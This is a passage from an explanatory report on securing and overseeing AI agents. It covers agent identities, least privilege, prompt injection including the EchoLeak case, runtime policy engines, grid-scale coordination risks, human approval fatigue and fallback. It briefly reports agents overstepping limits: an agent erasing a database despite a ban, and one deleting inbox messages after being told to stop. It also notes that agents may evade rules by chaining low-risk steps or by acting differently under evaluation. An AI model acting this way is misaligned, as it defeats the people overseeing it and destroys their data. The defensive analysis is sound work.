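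Running an agent under the login of the employee who started it prevents it from doing more than that employee could. But it also gives the agent all of the employee's rights, most of them irrelevant to the task, and other systems can't distinguish the agent from the person. The guidance recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys, listing these identities in a registry, and refusing access to any unlisted agent. The company can then withdraw one agent's rights without locking out an employee or stopping other agents.

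### Narrow rights that expire

A separate identity makes it possible to apply least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the rights its task requires. The online shop's refund agent needs to read the orders of the customer it has just identified and record a return on one of them, with the refund going to the card used for the purchase. It doesn't need a general customer service role. If ordinary code ties both rights to that customer's number, a request about anyone else's order fails, whatever the model writes.

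A company can also make an agent's access rights expire. A thief can use a permanent key until somebody notices the theft, but a credential that the company issues for one payment and cancels two minutes later is almost useless to steal. Expiry gives much less protection against an outsider who manipulates the agent while it is working, because the agent then has a valid credential and uses it on the outsider's behalf.

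The timing of permission checks also matters. In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use account-management functions because the system keeps relying on the stored approval. The company has also separated its agents poorly, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

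A check at each action would use the agent's rights at that moment and could compare the request with the ticket the agent is handling, but it would delay every tool call. It also helps only if it is specific enough. If the check verifies only that the agent may issue refunds, an agent that handles refunds will always pass, even when the request comes from an attacker. A better check verifies that the agent may issue this refund, to this customer, at the request of whoever asked for it.

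### The confused deputy

Computer systems have long failed to check on whose behalf a program is acting. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write to a protected directory where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

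The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it applies the patch and deletes the logs, even though the employee could not have deleted them directly.

In their procurement case, a company lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can use that tool to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm, because every action comes from a trusted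 agent.

The case is hypothetical, but it is useful because no single control would be enough to prevent it.

| Weakness | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One agent can change contracts and approve payments | Split these rights between agents | An attacker may manipulate both agents |
| The company reviewed access only at deployment | Check rights at each action | Requests within the agent's normal duties still pass |
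| A minor tool can direct the agent | Allow only approved tools and versions | An attacker may compromise an approved tool later |
| The tool's requests run with the agent's rights | Check the original requester's rights too | Every system on the way has to pass on the requester's identity |
| Other agents trust the output | Check important facts at their source | Each check takes time, and the source may be wrong |

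The control in the fourth row directly addresses the confused deputy problem and is probably the hardest to add to existing software. A payment system typically records which account submitted a payment, but it may have no field for the chain of people, tools and agents that led to the request.

Fraudsters have long tricked employees into acting for them, for example by phoning a clerk and posing as the chief executive. A clerk may find the voice odd or mention the call to a colleague, and usually makes one payment at a time. A manipulated AI agent can repeat the payment until it reaches a limit someone has set.

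### Text that works as an instruction

An attacker may be able to manipulate an agent without compromising any of its tools, by placing instructions in text the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the company's policy, the customer's message and the contents of any document it opens as one body of text. The model has learned to follow instructions in text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will follow the company's instructions and ignore an outsider's.

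*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct attack, the user writes the malicious instruction. In an indirect attack, the agent encounters the instruction in material it reads while working for a user, such as a web page or document, so the user may be the victim. Workflow agents are particularly exposed to indirect attacks because much of their work involves reading other people's documents.

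Older software had a related weakness. Badly written websites would run database commands that a visitor had typed into a form. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation. Developers train them to give some sources priority, and they also add filters for suspicious text. These measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

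The survey cites tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4 per cent of the agents were vulnerable to prompt injection. That figure, which would fit 17 models out of 18, is the share of models that an attack could deceive, not the share of attacks that succeeded. In other tests, attackers who adapted their methods to each of eight defences against indirect injection succeeded about half the time. All these results are from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how vulnerable today's models are, but they show that a defence may stop known attacks and still fail once an attacker adapts to it.

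The survey's main real-world example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, which searches a company's email and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider could have used the weakness to obtain sensitive company data without any action by an employee. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in 2025 and said no customers had been affected. The case also shows that read access carries risks. An attacker could not have used Copilot to pay an invoice, because it was mainly answering questions, but confidential information can leave a company even if the assistant changes no records.

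### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Since a company can't rely on the model to detect every malicious instruction, it needs controls that still work when the model follows one. Least privilege is one such control, but permissions that are each justified can still be harmful in combination. A customer service agent may need to read customer records and send email. With both permissions, it can also email a customer's record to a stranger.

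Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose judging each action in the light of what the agent has already done. They call the sequence of steps a path. Before the agent takes its next step, separate software that they call a policy engine applies a set of rules, each of which has the form

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1.

A is the agent's identity, P the path so far, s* the proposed action, and Σ a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. It is deterministic, so an auditor who enters the same four inputs later will get the same number.

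Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores most of these inputs. It gives 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not, whatever the agent did before. An instruction in the prompt, like Lemkin's ban on changes, is not a rule in this sense because nothing enforces it.

Suppose a shop labels its data by sensitivity, from 0 for the product catalogue to 4 for payment details, with customer records at 3. When an agent tries to send something outside the company, one of the proposed rules scores the action by dividing the highest level the agent has read during the task by 4, the top of the scale. If the agent has read only the catalogue, an email to an outside address scores 0. If it has read a customer record, the same email scores 0.75. The engine can store the highest level so far as a single number, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

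The engine combines the scores from all the rules as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ),

the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. If a second rule gives the email 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The company decides which totals let the action through, which pause it, for example for a person to review, and which block it and end the task.

This formula treats the rules as independent, although several may respond to the same feature of an action. If twenty rules each give a harmless email a score of 0.05, the total is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, which may be enough to block the email. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of rules can block actions that no single rule would. They recommend first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have done.

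Rules can use the shared record Σ to detect violations that no single agent commits. For example, a bank might have an information barrier to keep its traders from learning about upcoming mergers that its advisers know about. If an advisory agent reads about a merger and then delegates a task to a trading agent, the two actions together may breach the barrier even though each agent stays within its own permissions. A rule can detect this only if it has information about both agents.

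### What the rules miss

The email rule needs more work before a shop could use it. Nearly all the shop's customers have outside email addresses, and the agent reads a customer's record before confirming a change to an order, so nearly every confirmation would score 0.75. A better rule would compare the recipient with the address in the record, but an attacker could get the agent to change that address first. The shop could hold back personal data for a day after any change of address, though this would inconvenience honest customers. Path rules are a form of fixed-rule automation and share its limits.

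The rules also depend on the engine detecting each step. If an agent writes a short program that reads the record and sends the email, the engine may detect only one step, "run code". Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such programs in a closed environment that reports each operation, but they say that connecting it to the engine is an unsolved engineering problem. The engine can also miss risks that carry over between tasks, because their example ledger tracks data sensitivity separately for each active task. An agent that saved a customer's details in its notes on Monday might email them in a new task on Tuesday with a low score, unless the notes had kept the sensitivity label.

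An agent could also get around the rules by planning steps that each score low but together achieve something the company has prohibited. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents don't do this, but called the assumption fragile. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate warned that agents may behave differently under evaluation and may bypass their instructions to reach a goal.

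Finally, an agent can carry out a permitted sequence of actions based on false information. In the earlier invoice example, a rule could require the agent to verify the supplier's new bank details before paying, but the rule couldn't establish whether the verification was reliable.

The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops the software they use as an example. That software's scores are still estimates of severity, not measured probabilities. The argument that some rules need the history of a task doesn't depend on such measurements. It is still unknown how many violations a real set of rules would stop and how much legitimate work it would block.

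### False information between agents

A mistake or manipulation can pass from one agent to others. Suppose one agent updates a supplier's bank details from a forged email, a second checks the invoice against the supplier record and pays it, and a third compares the payment with the record and finds that they match. The two later checks give no protection against the forgery because both rely on the record that the first agent changed.

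If each of three agents independently missed 10 per cent of forgeries, all three would miss the same forgery in 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. If the second and third simply accepted the first one's output, the figure would be 10 per cent, a hundred times higher. Real systems fall between the two. Agents that run on the same model are probably nearer 10 per cent, as Anthropic found when it appointed a second agent as chief executive of its shop.

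Wrong data spread between programs long before AI agents existed. For example, a mistyped price in one database can appear on thousands of receipts. But conventional programs usually exchange values in fixed fields, where code can reject a missing number or an impossible date. Agents often exchange prose, and an invented explanation can look as complete as a correct one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a system whose agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another until they exhaust its computing resources. Some then produce false output, which the others accept as true.

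Manipulation can spread the same way, because one agent's output is part of the next one's input. In the tests that Chhabra and colleagues cite, every model was vulnerable to attacks that exploited its trust in another agent, and 94.4 per cent were vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. If 18 models were tested, the difference is a single model, which is weak evidence that trust between agents is the greater danger. But the results do suggest that a company shouldn't treat messages from its own agents as safe.

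The remedy is to send the evidence along with the conclusion. The paying agent should receive the original email and the supplier's old phone number, and ordinary code should mark the new bank details as unverified until someone has called that number. This brings back some of the work the company wanted to automate. The guidance also suggests having redundant agents check one another and requiring several to agree before riskier actions. That helps most if the agents use different models and sources, but this costs more to run and produces more disagreements for people to settle.

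### Many companies, one supplier

Agents at unconnected companies can fail at the same time if they use the same model. Klarna's assistant was built on OpenAI's models and Verizon's on Google's, and each developer supplies many other businesses. An outage at a developer can stop all its customers' agents at once. An update can change how they all interpret the same kind of request, and an attacker who finds a way to manipulate one agent can try it on the rest.

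Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of an agent failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company's agent fails per day, and its customers can often go elsewhere. If all the failures come from a shared model, the agents at all 100 companies fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. Each company's own record looks the same in both cases, so only someone who can see the whole market would notice the difference.

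The clearest precedents come from conventional software. The UK government's *Large load controllers*, a 2026 policy paper on companies that control smart appliances, cites attacks that exploited the suppliers SolarWinds and Kaseya. SolarWinds customers installed a software update that contained the attackers' code, and attackers used Kaseya's tools to reach the clients of IT service companies. A supplier can also cause widespread failure without an attack, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No comparable failure of AI agents through a shared model is well documented, so the size of this risk is largely inferred from other software.

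A company can keep a backup model from another developer. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with the other, so the company has to test both and repeat the tests after every update. For a shop whose agent issues refunds, waiting out an occasional outage may be cheaper. A shared supplier is a greater concern for electricity companies, because their customers all depend on the same grid.

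### Half a million batteries

Home batteries show how small actions can add up. A virtual power plant can send one instruction to thousands of them, and separate companies' batteries may also respond to the same electricity price. If 500,000 batteries each change their output by 5 kilowatts at the same moment, the total change is

500,000 × 5 kW = 2,500,000 kW = 2.5 GW.

If they stop supplying power or start charging, the grid is suddenly short by that amount.

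Great Britain's security standard sets limits of 1.32 gigawatts for ordinary sudden losses of supply and 1.8 gigawatts for infrequent ones, according to *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), an independent report for the energy regulator Ofgem. (NESO is the National Energy System Operator.) The batteries would exceed the larger limit by 39 per cent, and 360,000 of them would be enough to reach it.

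NESO secures the grid against the loss of any single unit, such as a large generator, but not against every combination of simultaneous losses. According to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), NESO concluded that covering them all would double its spending on the fast reserve that responds to falling frequency. It would also require more of this reserve than is currently available.

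In the same decision, Ofgem approved a reduction in the minimum inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds. For this calculation, these units are equivalent to gigawatt-seconds. With 102 of them, a shortage of 2.5 gigawatts makes the frequency fall at

(2.5 × 50) / (2 × 102) ≈ 0.61 hertz per second.

Without any response, grid frequency would drop from 50 to 48.8 hertz in about two seconds. At 48.8 hertz, Britain begins to disconnect customers automatically. In practice, large batteries and other fast reserves would start to respond within that time, so disconnection isn't certain. But NESO buys those reserves to cover smaller losses.

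The example is deliberately severe. According to the UK government, Britain's consumer-led flexibility, the electricity use that households and businesses can shift, totalled 2.5 gigawatts in 2023, so every participant would have had to shift at once. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) gives a target of 10 to 12 gigawatts by 2030, and 2.5 gigawatts would be a quarter of that or less. Bell understands that smart devices switching together already visibly affect the grid's frequency, but not yet enough to require much more reserve.

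Fixed-rule automation has caused a similar problem before. On 9 August 2019 a brief fault on one British power line led two large generating units to disconnect. Many small generators also disconnected, apparently because their protective devices each followed their own rule in reacting to the disturbance, and together they made the power shortage worse. The grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and the disruption affected more than a million customers.

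AI could make such coincidences more common if many controllers use the same forecasting model and therefore choose the same moment to charge. This could happen without an attacker or a common command, so it is hard to address by regulating individual firms. The UK government plans to impose cyber security duties on firms that can control at least 300 megawatts, equivalent to 60,000 of these batteries. Ten firms with 250 megawatts each would be below that threshold but could together move 2.5 gigawatts in response to the same price.

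### Delays, limits and separation

The simplest countermeasure is to spread the responses out. Bell recommends investigating small random delays for devices that respond to price changes, and Britain already requires home car chargers to have a random delay of up to 10 minutes by default. If the 500,000 batteries spread their responses evenly over 10 minutes, the change on the grid is about 4 megawatts per second instead of 2,500 megawatts at once. Power stations and large batteries can adjust quickly enough to match the slower change.

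The average battery would start five minutes late. If it missed five minutes of cheap charging at 5 kilowatts, the owner would have to buy about 0.4 kilowatt-hours later. At 20 pence more per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 8 pence each time, or nothing if the cheap period is long enough to fill the battery anyway. Delays don't suit batteries that the grid operator pays to respond to an emergency within a second, so the software has to distinguish a price signal from an emergency. An attacker who can fake an emergency can therefore avoid the delay.

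Rate limits do the same for agents in an office. A manipulated agent that issues a £50 refund every second pays out £180,000 in an hour, while a limit of 60 refunds an hour reduces this to £3,000. If the shop recalls a faulty kettle and 600 customers ask for refunds on the same morning, the same limit makes some of them wait up to ten hours, unless an employee raises it. An attacker who sends the agent a convincing fake recall notice might persuade it to ask an employee to raise the limit.

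Separating agents and devices limits how far a failure can spread. A company can run its billing and support agents in different environments with different credentials, and a virtual power plant can divide its batteries into groups that no single command can reach together. Operators can also send a new instruction to 1 per cent of devices first and wait for the result. These measures make routine work slower and more expensive. The support agent can no longer correct a bill itself, and the virtual power plant needs more time to deliver its full output.

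The checking software can also become a shared point of failure. If a company's policy engine stops working, the company must either halt all the agents that depend on it or let them continue unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues argue that halting is the only acceptable default where regulations require guaranteed controls, and they recommend keeping backup copies of the engine. Halting a refund agent makes customers wait, but stopping software that is balancing a local grid halfway through a sequence of switching operations could be more dangerous than letting it finish.

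## Human approval, supervision and fallback

When a technical limit stops an agent, the case often goes to a person. For example, an employee decides whether to raise the refund limit after a product recall, and a reviewer decides what happens to an action that the policy engine has paused. Human review makes the system safer only if the person deciding has the time, information, skill and authority to decide well.

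### Four arrangements

A company can have an employee approve every action before it takes effect, or only actions above a threshold, such as refunds over £100. It can also let the agent act while someone watches and can interrupt it, or have someone review a sample of completed cases.

| Arrangement | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Enough for each case, at the rate cases arrive | The proposed action, its effect and the evidence for it | Deciding the case unaided | To refuse, even when a queue is building up |
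| Approval above a threshold | Several minutes for each difficult case | The full history and the reason for the escalation | Experience of unusual cases | To refuse or choose a different action |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Continuous attention, and enough warning before harm occurs | A live view of the agent's work and of what is normal | Recognising trouble early and taking over | To stop the agent without asking a manager |
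| Review of samples afterwards | Flexible, but soon enough to reverse mistakes | A complete record of each sampled case | Judging cases and recognising patterns | To correct the case and change the agent's limits |

An approval step can let a person change an agent's proposed action as well as approve or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person who changes the details or adds context, and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call. An employee who sees that a refund is going to the wrong card can correct the card without rejecting the refund.

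### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 requests a day. If employees spend one minute approving each request, they need about 167 hours a day, which would occupy 24 people full-time at seven hours each. In one minute, an employee can read a summary but seldom has time to open the order, the policy and the earlier correspondence.

If the agent escalates 2 per cent of requests and each takes five minutes, the work falls to 1,000 minutes, about 17 hours, which three people can handle. But nobody reviews the other 9,800 requests. If 1 per cent of all requests are handled wrongly, there are 100 mistakes a day. An escalation rule no better than chance would send two of them to the reviewers. A good rule might send 50, which would still leave 50 undetected by the reviewers.

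Reviewing a random 1 per cent of the unseen requests, at five minutes each, would add about eight hours of work a day. Over a few weeks this gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it is slow to find a particular fault. If the agent misreads a rule that affects one request in 1,000, it makes about ten such mistakes a day. A day's sample has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. After two weeks the chance is about 75 per cent, but by then some 140 customers have had the wrong answer.

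Live supervision suits this work poorly. Ten thousand requests a day is about seven a minute around the clock, so a supervisor can follow only totals, such as refunds per hour. Those totals would show a sudden surge but not a small, steady number of wrongful refusals.

### Bainbridge's ironies

These calculations assume that an employee reads the four-hundredth case as carefully as the fourth. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why this is unlikely. It examines industrial plants and aircraft in which automation does the routine work and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are the hardest tasks, and operators no longer get practice from the easier ones.

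Watching a machine that rarely fails is difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails, and in Ohio in 2003 nobody did. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

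Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without use and the operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system can't prepare this way, even though an emergency requires more skill than normal running.

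Companies also contradict themselves when they install a computer because it decides better or faster than the people who must check it. Bainbridge called this checking an "impossible task" because people can't verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge was writing about computers whose rules engineers had fully specified. A language-model agent has no such rules for a supervisor to check against. It can explain its actions in words, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these explanations may not give the real reasons for the actions. They argue that agents make oversight harder because they produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. They also think testing before deployment can't replace supervision, since nobody can list every sequence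 of actions an agent might take.

This position paper chiefly argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Much of the research it draws on concerns chatbots or older automation, so the long-term effect of supervising agents is still largely an inference.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Some of the clearest experiments on over-reliance come from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong suggestion and see who accepts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion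 was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group's diagnostic scores averaged 84.9 per cent and the second group's averaged 14 percentage points lower. The training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it reduced their effect, because every participant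 had taken it.

The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from their initial judgement to the AI's 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7 per cent is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because it also counts assessments in which the advice was right. Making their own estimate first may have helped the pathologists resist wrong advice. A company could likewise ask an approver for a decision before showing the agent's.

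All three experiments test decision-support tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval of an agent's actions, with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 60 per cent of these seven. A second group, for whom a model allowed some actions automatically and escalated the rest, blocked 54 per cent.

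A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 40 per cent of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant added. That is a less convincing explanation for why 12 of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison. The experiment does show that people decide little in advance when the rule they write tells the assistant to ask again later.

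### What users approve in practice

Field data come mostly from software development. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to supervising the agent.

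The interruptions show that some users are watching, but not that they would notice a dangerous command. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. Across Anthropic's customers, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones, so there was less oversight where mistakes are probably harder to recognise.

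Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence about attention. Users approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. People can judge a plan against what they want, but this is harder with one command in a long series, so they mostly just click to approve.

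Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command to test whether they were paying attention. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

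Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and developers might check commands more carefully when their own projects could be damaged. The lack of personal stakes is a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because it applied from the start. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

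Badly designed approval requests further weaken human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking ("YOLO mode"), and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains. A message such as "This will delete 1,200 customer records" would make the consequences clearer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests or give them harmless-looking summaries.

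Suppose this evidence applies to the staffing example, and employees who approve everything notice 14 per cent of mistakes. Their 167 hours of work would then stop 14 of the day's 100 mistakes. If they notice 80 per cent in a short queue of difficult cases, they would stop more mistakes with a tenth of the work, provided the escalation rule sends them at least 18 of the 100. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that escalating everything a coding agent does can be less safe than escalating less, because reviewers tire. The percentages for a refund desk are guesses, and a company would have to measure its own by planting known mistakes in the queue.

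### How much time each sector allows

Whether a person should approve an agent's action beforehand or review it afterwards depends on how quickly a mistake causes harm and whether anyone can reverse it. If an agent wrongly refuses a £30 refund, a reviewer can find the case the next day and pay the customer, so reviewing samples is often enough. But a fraudster who receives a large payment can move the money on within hours. A shop might therefore review small refunds afterwards and require approval for anything over £500.

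A person should approve a database deletion before the agent carries it out, because a review the next day would be too late. Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent erased, but other companies may have no usable copy. Deletions are rare in normal work, so an approver can examine each request without tiring. A company shouldn't rely on the approver alone, though. It can also keep copies that the agent has no permission to delete, and hold deleted data for 30 days before erasing it, so that a deletion can be reversed.

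On a power grid, a large disturbance may leave only seconds, too few for any approval, so employing more people doesn't help.

### When approval makes control less safe

In a fast control loop, waiting for human approval can cause harm even if the operator makes the right decision on the information shown. Suppose a grid area is 70 megawatts short and an AI controller proposes raising generation by 70 megawatts. The operator takes three minutes to check and approve the proposal. By then the wind has picked up and the area has a surplus of 40 megawatts, which the approved order raises to 110. An automatic controller that measured again every few seconds would have adjusted generation as the wind changed.

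The system also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't answer. If it acts anyway after ten seconds, approval is a formality when the operator is busiest. If it does nothing, the grid doesn't respond when an operator has 30 requests on the screen and can't answer them in time.

Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In their guidance on operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may not meet strict timing requirements. That leaves conventional automation to control the fastest functions. Where an AI system controls equipment directly, three measures can replace human approval of each action.

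Engineers can decide in advance what range of actions is safe and enforce it with ordinary code. For example, the code might keep a hydropower station's output between 20 and 60 megawatts and limit changes to 2 megawatts a minute, regardless of the AI controller's commands. People approve the range rather than each action, and they have weeks to study it. Every combination of actions within the range has to be safe, which is harder to establish when the controller runs several stations at once.

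**Independent protection.** A relay that measures the current with its own sensor and trips its own breaker still works if the AI system fails or an attacker takes it over, but only as long as the AI system can't change the relay's settings. The relay can also trip unnecessarily, which disconnects equipment that the rest of the grid may need.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which control reverts to a system without AI, and keeping the ability to return to traditional automation or manual operation. For the hydropower station, the fallback might be a conventional controller that runs continuously beside the AI system and receives the same measurements but sends no commands. If the AI controller's output leaves the permitted range or its data are more than ten seconds old, the conventional controller takes over, starting from the current output to avoid a sudden jump. Operators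 need to practise the switch under real conditions, because a backup that nobody has used for two years may have outdated settings.

The fallback also has to start in time. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted the automation to monitor for unusual changes too, and thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If an AI controller has to make steadily larger corrections to keep the voltage normal, this should trigger an alarm before the voltage changes.

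In an office, fallback depends mainly on having enough staff. If the refund agent stops and each of its 10,000 daily requests takes a clerk six minutes, the work needs 1,000 hours a day, or about 143 people. A company that has kept only three reviewers can't provide that. It could revert to a scripted form for simple returns and handle urgent cases first, but only if it has maintained the form and decided beforehand which cases are urgent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend stopping agents in uncertain situations, but this is safe only if the company can handle the requests that then queue up.

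### Lost skills and the off switch

Keeping enough people doesn't guarantee that they can still do the work. In 1983, Bainbridge feared that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen in customer service, where the first reviewers have handled thousands of refunds themselves but their successors may have seen only the agent's summaries.

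Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift or, where that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. A refund desk can give employees similar practice cheaply by sending them 2 per cent of ordinary requests without the agent's proposal. Their decisions can also be compared with the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating staff between tasks and training them to recognise fatigue. For control rooms, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about, so Bainbridge thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, which conflicts with the savings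 that usually justify automating.

Someone must also have the authority to switch the agent off. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators had the means and the confidence to run the plant themselves. After a company replaces its clerks with an agent, the night shift may have only technicians, who can stop the agent but can't tell whether its refunds are wrong.

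*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) describes a similar division in German government offices. Specialist units, such as those for data protection, can veto a project, but they usually become involved only when it starts or changes. The departments that use the software every day are short of time and digital skills. An official who notices an agent making mistakes may therefore lack the authority to stop it, and the unit with that authority may not be monitoring it. The study is based on six interviews, so it can't show how common this problem is.

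A company can name a person on every shift who may stop the agent without asking a manager, and make clear that an unnecessary stop won't count against them. The off switch has to work outside the model, for example by withdrawing the agent's permissions. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The supplier of a purchased system may control the switch, so CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to secure control over disabling AI features when they buy equipment.

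### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, a company gives an agent little freedom at first and more as its record improves. A refund agent might first draft decisions for employees, then pay refunds of up to £20 itself, then up to £50. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend this approach, which includes reducing the agent's access after failures.

Telukunta and colleagues propose tying these changes to an error budget, an idea from software operations. If the company accepts errors in 0.5 per cent of refunds, the budget is 50 wrong refunds in every 10,000. While the agent stays within the budget, it keeps or gains autonomy. Once the budget is used up, more of its cases go to employees. The decision is then based on measured errors instead of a manager's impression after a few good weeks. Early mistakes are small, and employees stay in practice because they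 still handle many of the cases.

However, the measurement depends on someone finding the mistakes. If approvers notice only 14 per cent of them, an agent that makes 100 mistakes appears to make 14. Independent review of random samples is therefore a better basis for promoting an agent than the number of proposals that employees rejected.

The more serious objection is that good performance on routine cases reveals little about rare ones. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous and the agent gets half of those wrong. It then fails dangerously once in 20,000 cases, and the chance that it completes 10,000 cases without any such failure is

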